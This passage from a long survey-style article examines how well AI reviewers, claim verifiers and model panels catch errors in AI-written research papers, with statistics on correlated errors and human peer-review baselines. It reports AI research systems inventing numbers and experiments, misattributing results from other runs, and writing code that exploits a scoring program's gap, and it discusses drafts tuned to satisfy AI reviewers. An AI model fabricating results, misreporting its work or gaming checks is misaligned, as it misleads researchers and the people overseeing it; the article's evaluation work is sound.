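| Second human committee | 48% | 17% | 66% |

The model may have seen the older decisions in training, so the 2025 papers are the fairer test. On those papers, the Automated Reviewer and the human committee had the same balanced accuracy but made opposite mistakes. The committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted. The Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, three times the human rate. That is a serious drawback if its job is to stop bad papers. The comparison is approximate because the two conferences received different papers.

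Even a perfect prediction of acceptance would reveal little about whether a model can find errors, because committees reject sound papers that lack novelty and accept papers with mistakes that nobody noticed. A model could match many of their decisions by judging the topic, the writing and the size of the reported gain, without checking any numbers. Combining the five reviews by consensus may also drop a mistake that only one of them mentions. Lu and colleagues list wrong implementations, faulty experiments and inaccurate citations among the common faults of the AI Scientist's papers, but their test of the Automated Reviewer compares only decisions, so it doesn't measure what share of these faults the reviewer catches.

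*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) shows that papers with higher review scores can contain more errors. The researchers had their system write 18 papers that extended published work, and an AI reviewer scored them from 1 to 10. For one topic, the researchers chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.5. When they read the higher-scoring papers, they found more invented numbers and claims. At least two of the three papers they selected as their best still described additional experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions forbade this. Such inventions often appeared in minor analyses, where a reader is less likely to look for them.

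### Real numbers from the wrong run

An AI research system usually leaves behind its code, logs and result files, so a reviewer can check the paper against them. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor built to do this and to find faults such as hard-coded results and methods that are described in the paper but missing from the code.

Real numbers used in the wrong place are a bigger problem than invented ones, however. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems. A judge model had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. The paper on night-shift nurses,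 for example, might report a gain for all the nurses when the script had computed it only for those who opened the messages.

In this study, searching the files for each number would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the words around a number point to the right result. It certified 85 numbers, and human annotators could trace 78 of them (92 percent) to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and annotators could trace most of the rest too. A number that fails the check therefore needs a second look but isn't necessarily wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

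The count of 21 sound papers is also uncertain. The researchers had a different model judge a sample of 30 submissions with the same instructions, and it passed twice as many as the original judge.

### ScientistOne: a source for every claim

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that records evidence while it plans and writes a paper, whereas FactReview has to search for evidence after somebody else has written one. Before drafting, a model writes an outline that tags every factual claim with its source. Code then checks that each source exists and that the paper's main score matches the best run. Another model call looks for contradictions, missing comparisons and overstated claims, and a rewrite corrects or removes the faulty claims. The system repeats these steps up to twice before it writes the full text.

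Writing the full text can introduce new errors, for example when a paraphrase changes a claim. A component called the Claim Verifier therefore checks the draft again, with a different method for each type of claim.

| Type of claim | Source the writer has to name | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A log line, an earlier result or the result of a further experiment | Code compares the two values and allows a 5 percent difference |
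| Citation | An entry in the bibliography | A model judges whether the abstract of the cited work supports the sentence |
| Method | A passage in the experiment log | The wording has to overlap with the passage |

The system drops claims without a source and rewrites sentences that fail. It releases a paper only when no serious violation remains.

Meng and colleagues then audited 75 papers by five AI research systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had written three papers on each of five computing problems. The audit reran the submitted code, looked up the references, and had models compare the methods section with the code.

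| System | Reported score reproduced | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Four of the seven score errors by AI Scientist-v2 were misattributions like those Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. The model that wrote the paper had access to results from every stage of the search and reported one from a different version of the code than the one submitted. In one case, the submitted version scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39. The system's poor result for matching methods is partly due to how the researchers had to adapt it to these problems.

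An AI reviewer also scored the 75 papers, but its scores did not reflect these differences well. DeepScientist and AI Scientist-v2 both averaged 2.5 out of 10, although one reported a reproducible score in nearly every paper and the other in fewer than half.

ScientistOne's papers still contained errors. One describes a solver guided by a language model, but the submitted code follows a fixed routing method and never calls a language model. Another includes code that exploits a gap in the scoring program by reordering a table's columns differently in each block of rows. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher had found the same exploit. The audit flags such code only if it receives at least three of five votes for a violation. AI-Researcher's version reached that threshold, but DeepScientist's received two votes and ScientistOne's received one, so the audit recorded no violations for ScientistOne.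 Requiring only one vote would have caught all three, but it would also have flagged three AutoResearchClaw papers, and it's unclear whether those were real violations.

The audit can miss other errors too. People confirmed the score, reference and rule violations that it flagged, but nobody systematically looked for ones it had missed. Its reference check tests only whether the cited work exists.

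The Claim Verifier matched 627 of 639 numbers to their sources. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as a hardware specification of 80 GB, and at most four were real mismatches. However, the verifier compares each number with the log line that the writing model selected, so it would miss a number taken from the wrong run if the model also tagged that run. The separate check of the main score would catch this error, but it covers only one number per paper.

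### ScientistCrew: code where code can decide

*SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system that starts from finished experiments and writes the paper with 30 specialised agents. It follows the rule "decide in code whatever code can decide", much as the gates for clinical manuscripts do. Every number in the paper has a short program that recalculates it from the raw results, and the system reruns the program whenever an agent edits the text. Code also checks that quotations appear in the cited abstract and rejects a claim of significance if the p-value is too high. Models decide only what requires reading, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence. When a check fails, the agent that made the error gets the reason and up to two attempts to fix it.

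In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors and raised 8 false alarms. Many of the errors had little to do with science, and the largest group concerned layout, such as figures placed far from the text that mentions them.

To test the models that check citations and claims, Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong citations and six exaggerated claims in a finished paper. The models caught all 11 in each of three runs. They also checked six unaltered citations and 19 unaltered claims three times, and raised no false alarms on the citations and two on the claims. But the researchers had chosen unaltered sentences that the system had already accepted once, so few false alarms were likely.

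In a harder test, two people manually audited two papers written by ScientistCrew and three by a single Claude agent that had received the same materials.

| Checked in the five papers | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 618 | 1 |
| Sentences with citations | 82 | 1 |
| References | 78 | 0 |
| Claims | 179 | 5, and 1 disputed |

The wrong number and the faulty citation were both in papers by the single agent. The remaining errors were claims that went beyond what the experiments showed. One ScientistCrew paper stated that wrong labels lower the accuracy of linear classifiers, but the study tested only logistic regression, one type of linear classifier. On the two topics both systems covered, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although ScientistCrew generated about 90 times as much text while producing its papers. Four papers are too few to tell which system is more accurate, but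 they give little reason to expect that the extra agents prevent this kind of error.

ScientistCrew's design led its claim checker to miss the exaggeration. One agent lists every claim that the data support, and the checker compares the paper with that list. The list included a correct claim about logistic regression, and the checker accepted the paper's broader sentence after linking it to that claim. When the same checker read the finished paper without the list, it flagged the sentence. A list of approved claims can therefore make a reviewer less critical, whereas lists of expected facts helped judge models find omissions in clinical notes.

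Nguyen and Bagci responded by having the agent also list what the study did not test, such as other linear classifiers. They then ran three versions of the check on the five papers.

| Check | Exaggerated claims caught (of 5) | Acceptable claims flagged (of 173) |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim checker | 3 | 24 |
| Claim checker with a list of what the study did not test | 4 | 21 |
| Code that searches for terms on that list | 2 | 12 |

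The improvement was one more exaggerated claim caught, and the researchers designed the new rules after seeing these errors. Precision was low in every version. Even with the new list, a person would have to read 25 flags to find four exaggerated claims. The false-alarm rate was 12 percent, well above the 4 percent in the test with planted errors. ScientistCrew also has no check that the text matches the figures and tables it describes, and the claim and citation checkers missed one such mismatch in an earlier run.

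### The same session, a fresh session or a different model

ScientistOne used the same model for writing and checking. This may work badly, especially if the check happens in the conversation that produced the text. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests that a model's first answer influences its later judgements, that models tend to agree and to favour their own text, and that they lose track of details in long conversations. A model checking in a fresh session doesn't see the earlier conversation, and a different model may also miss different errors.

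*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares these options on 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the documents and then planted five errors in each. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, including the six in the table. Song calculated an F1 score for each session, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and then averaged the scores.

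| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |

A fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than the same session, which could be chance. The significant advantage that *Cross-Context Review* reported came from the first of three runs. GPT-5.4's lead over the fresh Claude session could also be chance. In the table, only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session, and it did worse. The precision figures are probably too low, because Song counted every flag that didn't match a planted error as a false positive.

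Song found a clearer difference when combining two reviews. In the first run, two fresh Claude sessions together caught 64 of the 150 errors (42.7 percent), while one fresh Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session caught 85 (56.7 percent). Both models caught 35 of those 85 errors, an overlap of 41.2 percent. Across all runs, the errors caught by two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52.2 percent on average. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58 percent.

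GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was better at finding these errors, rather than because it was a different model. It caught 64 in a single review, as many as two Claude sessions together. The fairest comparison is with two GPT-5.4 reviews, which was possible for 29 documents. Two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 of the 145 errors in those documents and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could be chance. The plan-checking experiment by Jiang and colleagues has the same ambiguity, because the verifier that helped another model's plans was also the stronger planner.

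The experiment has other weak points, most of which Song points out:

- **Session records.** Song has no original output from any of the 360 Claude sessions, only transcribed summaries. In one run, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so Song excluded that run. The remaining Claude records are unverified.
- **Failed calls.** Song also excluded 14 failed calls to the other models. Counting them as reviews with no findings would lower GPT-5.4's F1 to 30.9 percent.
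- **Choice of run.** Both headline percentages come from the best pairings. In other runs, the mixed pair caught as little as 44.7 percent and two Claude sessions as little as 30 percent.
- **Scoring.** Software matched findings to errors by line number and Korean keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English, so the software may have missed some of Claude's catches.

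The results also varied by type of document. On tutorials, all six arrangements with a different model had a higher F1 than all four with Claude. On code, the fresh Claude session did best, with 40.7 percent against 37.2 percent for GPT-5.4. Song did not test whether these differences were significant, and the sample included no research papers, so the differences are only weak evidence about which pairing would suit an AI-written paper.

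Whether a model reviews its own work probably matters most when the reviewer has to judge overall quality. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that models favour their own text most clearly when they score or compare free-form writing. The study tested whether four models would accept software-verified corrections to their own drafts, and found that the bias was weak or absent. A model may therefore be acceptable for checking the numbers in its own paper against a log, but a poor judge of whether the paper is good.

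### Writing for the checker

Many of these systems use reviews to improve drafts as well as to judge them. Jr. AI Scientist revises its papers three times, partly in response to AI reviewers that comment on unclear methods or missing details. These comments can lead to real improvements, but a writer can also satisfy them by adding plausible details. If the reviewer doesn't check whether an experiment took place, an invented experiment may satisfy it as well as a real one.

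In a test of automated rewriting, *Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial edits raised the AI reviewer's overall score for 36 percent of papers. The researchers link this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Ananya (2026) also reports that AI vetting tools are easy to fool, in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that aiming for good AI reviews could also affect which questions researchers choose, because an AI reviewer may favor a paper that answers familiar objections over one whose importance is hard to demonstrate in advance.

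On the table-ordering problem, ScientistOne's solutions exploited the fixed scoring program more often when the system could test more versions of each idea. Almost none did with up to four versions, about half did with eight, and about 70 percent did with 20. These figures come from single runs and concern code rather than prose, but a writer that repeatedly revises its draft against one reviewer is in a similar position.

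Checks against raw results are harder to satisfy by rewriting, because new wording doesn't change what a program calculates. But ScientistCrew's code rejects only the terms an agent has listed, so a writer barred from generalising to "linear classifiers" could write "simple models" instead. A final reviewer whose comments never reach the writer would be a further safeguard. If drafts kept improving by the regular reviewer's standards but not by the final reviewer's, the writer would probably be learning to satisfy the regular reviewer instead of correcting the paper.

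## Eight models reviewing 1,404 submissions: how far AI reviewers share errors

Designers often add reviewers to a panel hoping that each will catch errors the others miss. If *k* reviewers each miss an error with probability *p*, and their misses are independent, all of them miss it with probability *p*^k. Three independent reviewers that each miss 30 percent of errors would together miss 2.7 percent, and eight would miss fewer than one error in 10,000.

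The system in *MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026) relies on this calculation to catch invented references. A single checker that accepts fewer fakes usually also rejects more real references. The system tries to avoid this trade-off by using three agents with different sources of evidence, thresholds and criteria. It accepts a reference automatically only if all three agents accept it, and it sends ambiguous cases to a person. If each agent accepts a fake with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three accept the same fake is *p*³.

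In a test on 5,094 references, MAVERICK reached a clear verdict on 93.4 percent, leaving roughly 340 for people to check, and accepted none of the 1,280 fabricated ones. Dong and colleagues call this consistent with a joint error rate of at most 0.0024 percent, the rate for three independent agents that each accept up to 2.9 percent of fakes. But zero errors in 1,280 cases is also consistent with a true rate of about 0.23 percent, almost 100 times higher. If the agents each accepted 2.9 percent of fakes and always made the same mistakes, about 37 fakes would have passed. The test is therefore evidence that the agents' errors don't overlap completely, but it is too small to show that the errors are independent.

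All eleven systems that Litvak tested missed the same seven of his 100 planted errors. If their misses were independent, multiplying their miss rates would give the chance that all eleven miss a given error, which is 0.00015, or about 0.015 errors in 100. Some of the eleven were versions of the same model, which probably share many mistakes. But even if we keep only the best GPT, Claude and Gemini configurations and the two commercial services, we would expect all five to miss two errors under independence, and they all missed at least seven.

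### Eight models and four stages of review

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested whether AI reviewers correct one another on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. People presumably wrote most of these papers. The eight models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, according to a news report on the study, Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The researchers compared the models with the human record at four stages: independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among the reviewers, and the area chair's decision.

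Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as humans' scores agreed with each other, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. All eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. The eight models' combined reviews missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

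In Kim and colleagues' study of Nature-family papers, an AI reviewer raised about 27 percent of a human reviewer's points. If eight reviewers each did so independently, they would together miss only 8 percent of the points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers and different rules for matching points, but such a large gap is hard to explain without a lot of overlap between the models. Kim and colleagues also found far more overlap between the points of different AI reviewers (21 percent) than between those of different human reviewers (3 percent). *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar "hivemind effect" in AI reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference, with excessive agreement both within and across papers.

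The 33 to 47 percent is not a share of real errors, however, because human reviews are an unreliable record of a paper's errors. A fair human baseline would be the share of one reviewer's points that none of eight other people mention. That share could also be large, since human reviewers raise so few of the same points.

In the last stage, nine AI systems acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read the human reviews. In one case that Newsroom America describes, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but a majority recommended rejection after reading the human reviews.

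Part of this difference arises because the real area chairs read the human reviews before deciding, so anyone who reads the same reviews has a better chance of predicting their decisions, regardless of the reviews' quality. A fairer test would give both sets of reviews to a new human chair, or compare the decisions with a measure other than the original outcome, such as errors found later.

Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including more diverse models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None made the reviewers' judgements independent again while also improving the panel's scores. Both conditions matter, because adding random noise to the reviewers' scores would make their errors less correlated but would also make the scores worse.

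### The effective number of reviewers

A standard formula shows how much correlation costs. Suppose each reviewer's score contains an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *ρ*. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent scores has an error variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

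*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The effective number of reviewers equals the actual number when *ρ* is 0 and falls to one when *ρ* is 1. For values in between, it never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however many reviewers the designer adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models, most of them now old, from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The table shows what the formula gives for other panel sizes and for a much lower correlation.

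| Reviewers | Effective number at *ρ* = 0.391 | Effective number at *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Upper limit | 2.6 | 10 |

Going from five reviewers to twenty adds less than half an effective reviewer at the correlation Kohli measured. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with about 0.04 expected if their errors were independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the effective number of reviewers between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, so the reasoning seems to have led them to the same mistakes more often. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the effective number was 1.99.

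Kohli's effective number is close to the 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, but the two figures measure different things. Kohli compares a panel with independent copies of its own members, whereas *Second Opinions or Echoes?* compares it with people, so the latter figure also depends on how accurate a single model is. If a model's score had half the error variance of a human's, eight identical models would be worth two independent human reviewers, although their effective number would be one. Human reviewers also share some errors, so three of them are worth fewer than three independent ones.

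The formula applies to averages, and only approximately to majority votes. It doesn't predict how many errors a panel will catch if it keeps every reviewer's findings.

### Models from different companies

Choosing reviewers from different companies, a common recommendation, seems to reduce shared errors only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42 percent on the larger one, compared with 33 and 13 percent for random choices among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

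In Kohli's panel, the mean error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all had models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

Even a real drop in correlation may change little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between those errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

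*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the reviewers were independent, and the second is any extra overlap. The formula also works for missed errors. For reviewers A and B in the opening example, it gives a correlation of 0.13.

Suppose two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate but less similar checker, so that the correlation is 0.26, lowers this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 15 percent lowers it to 6.8 percent, so improving the checkers' accuracy can help more than making them less similar.

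Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the mean correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The gain that Song found from adding a different model may likewise have come more from accuracy than from the model being different.

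Giving reviewers different tools may do more. On astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between the planted errors that different systems caught. For particular kinds of error, the lowest correlations were between Skepthical, which always opens the cited papers, and Claude Code, a coding agent that wrote its own checks in Python. The correlation between these two was only about 0.04 for both citation errors and numerical errors. The published rates imply the following counts.

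| Planted errors | Skepthical | Claude Code | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers (45) | 36 | 41 | 44 |
| Citations (45) | 21 | 12 | 27 |

Both systems had the same reviewing instructions, so a different way of working was enough to make them miss different errors. Although their misses were nearly independent, 18 of the 45 citation errors still got past both systems, because each was fairly weak at checking citations on its own.

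In two tests, Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that switching to another model service reduced shared failures more than changing where the models got their evidence, the opposite of what he had predicted. Switching services changed other things besides the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model diversity. Still, designers should not assume that giving two reviewers different sources makes them independent.

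### Hard errors or shared flaws

Reviewers can miss the same errors without sharing a flaw, simply because some errors are hard to catch. Suppose a set of 1,000 errors contains 900 easy ones, which each reviewer misses 20 percent of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each reviewer misses 95 percent of the time. Each reviewer misses 275 errors on average. Even if the reviewers' misses on any particular error are independent, all eight will miss about 66 of the same hard errors. An estimate based only on the average miss rate would predict almost no errors missed by all eight.

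*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that differences in question difficulty explain much of the correlation in earlier work. When its statistical model allowed some questions to be harder than others, the remaining correlation between language models was much smaller. Zinner reports a similar result for 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median agreement between two models' failures, beyond what chance would produce, was 0.498, but after adjusting for question difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018. In a new panel of ten model services answering 1,500 fresh questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

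But these adjustments estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model overlooks missing information, questions about missing information will look hard, and the adjustment will remove the shared weakness that a designer worries about. All seven errors that Litvak's systems missed were omissions. The counts can't show whether omissions are difficult or the models share a blind spot.

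Comparing models with people helps separate the two explanations. If models share errors because some papers are hard to judge, human reviewers should share errors on those papers too. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, human reviewers' scoring errors were much less correlated than the models'. Kohli also measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, a measure that doesn't depend on the models. Nine independent models with the same accuracy would have reached about 94 percent in a majority vote, but the real panel reached 72 percent. Sorting the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty explained 7 percent of this gap, and ten levels explained 13.5 percent. Across all the datasets, at least two thirds of the gap remained unexplained.

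Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sentence datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The human estimate came from drawing ten labels at random for each pair. If we treat those ten labels as a panel, the formula gives a correlation of 0.08 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The draws for a given pair are independent, so all of the human correlation comes from some pairs being harder than others. It is less than half the models' correlation on two of the datasets and about half on the third.

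One weakness of the human comparison is that human reviewers may be noisier than models. If two people share a bias but one is tired and the other is in a hurry, their errors will be less correlated than those of two models with the same bias and steadier scores. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference on conference papers, because single models matched human scores about as well as other humans did, which suggests that models and humans had similar total error.

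The right answers also come from human judgement, which is a bigger problem. If most human reviewers overrate papers on a fashionable topic, their shared mistake becomes part of the standard. If all eight models then correctly score such a paper lower, they will appear wrong in the same direction. Some of the models' correlated "errors" could therefore be correct judgements. Tests with planted errors avoid this problem, and models still miss some of the same errors, but those tests have no matching panel of human reviewers.

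Difficulty alone also doesn't easily explain the agreement on wrong answers that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured. It can explain why two models both fail a question, but not directly why they choose the same wrong option. They could do so because that option is tempting, and it might tempt people as well.

A ninth model will probably miss the same errors as the other eight, whether those errors are hard for everyone or just for models. The cause matters when deciding whether to add a human reviewer instead. A person will often miss errors that are hard for everyone, but if only the models tend to miss them, a person is a much better addition than another model.

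### When reviewers read one another's reviews

Human committees discuss papers partly so that reviewers can correct each other. After the models in Wei and colleagues' experiment read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not match human assessments any better. The shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. Eight similar scores after a discussion therefore give a chair less evidence than eight similar scores from separate reviews.

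*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) isolated the effect of reading other opinions. Six open models, fairly small and now old, judged whether texts such as chatbot requests were harmful. Each model judged each text first alone, then again after a message from six invented peers, who either abstained or all gave the wrong answer. The panel flagged a text if at least four of the six models did. The table shows how often harmless texts were flagged.

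| What the models saw | Average model | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who called the text harmful | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting removed many of the individual models' false alarms when the models saw no misleading opinions, but it removed none and made the result worse when they did. For example, all six models called the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they saw it alone, but unsafe after reading the misleading message.

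When each model raises a false alarm on most harmless texts, a majority will almost always flag them, even if the models' remaining errors are independent. The 100 percent can therefore be explained without correlation between the models. The shared message led to this result by making every model less accurate. Choosing models from different families would not have prevented this, since the six already came from five families.

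The models followed messages pushing them towards a flag 75 percent of the time, but followed those pushing them towards "safe" only 17 percent of the time. If reviewers of papers behaved similarly, an unfounded criticism would spread through a panel more easily than an unfounded reassurance. Paper reviewers may behave differently, because safety training may make models especially cautious about harmful content. Facing six peers who all agree is also an extreme test. With a single wrong peer, the share of correct "safe" verdicts that flipped rose by only about 12 points, and the largest of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, changed its verdicts much less than most of the others.

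These results are a reason to collect every review before any reviewer sees anyone else's. A designer who wants later reviewers to build on earlier notes, as at AAAI-26, could still save each reviewer's independent findings first, then use both the independent and revised findings when merging the reviews.

### Keeping every finding or taking a vote

How much reviewers' shared mistakes hurt a panel depends on whether the panel keeps every finding or takes a majority vote. If only two of eight reviewers report an error in a submission, the panel catches it by keeping every finding but misses it by voting.

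This is why Litvak's pooled systems caught 93 errors when the best single system caught 71, while the panels in the table below barely beat their best member or did worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and the other four rows come from Kohli.

| Task | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 71.8% | 72.0% |
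| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because a designer needs an answer key to know which model is best. On the main set of sentence pairs, the average model was right only 67.5 percent of the time, so the panel still did better than a model chosen at random. Kohli also tried two more sophisticated voting methods, one that weights the models by their accuracy and one that estimates each model's error pattern from the votes alone. At best, they closed only 11 percent of the gap between the panel and a panel of equally accurate but independent models.

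On the law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but a correct answer is useful only if someone can recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to recover them. That conclusion overstates what the models know if each question has four options, because 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer about 99 percent of the time.

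Pooled findings have the same limitation, but a finding usually comes with something to check. If one reviewer reports that a paper gives 400 nurses in the abstract and 380 in the table, a reader can quickly confirm it, even if seven other reviewers missed it. An overall score of 6 out of 10 can't be checked this way. It therefore makes sense to pool specific findings, verify each one, and be cautious about a panel's scores. Voting on findings can still be worthwhile when false alarms are a serious problem, as with the repeated reviews of credit memos, if most of the reviewers usually catch the errors that matter.

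Agreement among models is some evidence that an answer is right. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent when at least one disagreed. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. At the 90.9 percent rate, an editor who skips every item on which a panel agrees would miss a wrong answer in about one of every eleven items skipped.

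Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some of these shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example that an earlier trial found a gain of at least 40 minutes and that the gain was less than 40 minutes. Exactly one must be true, so two models that accept both have made the same error. In their tests, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could prove that at least 11 percent were. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models that rarely contradict themselves will mostly make errors of that kind.

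## AI reviewers against a single human reviewer

A panel of AI reviewers may catch more errors than the person it assists or replaces, even if its members make many of the same mistakes. Whether it does depends on how many errors one human reviewer finds. Medical journals have measured that number since the 1990s by planting errors in papers and sending the papers to their own reviewers.

### Two or three errors out of nine

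Most of the evidence comes from three trials. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious report about a migraine treatment and sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* (*Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, 1998). Godlee, Gale and Martyn altered a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). Schroter, Black and colleagues altered three reports of randomised trials and sent them to *BMJ* reviewers (*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, 2008).

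| Trial | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of major, 23% of minor |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 major (29 to 33%) |

According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal asked 607 people to take part in the Schroter trial. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the number who reviewed each paper. It also reports that the lowest average was 2.58 major errors found, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so reviewers who found one or four were both fairly typical.

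These averages may be too low, because a reviewer who has found two fatal mistakes can recommend rejection without listing the rest. But this explains only part of the result. In the Baxt trial, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39 percent of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found only 17 percent. Of all the reviewers, 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

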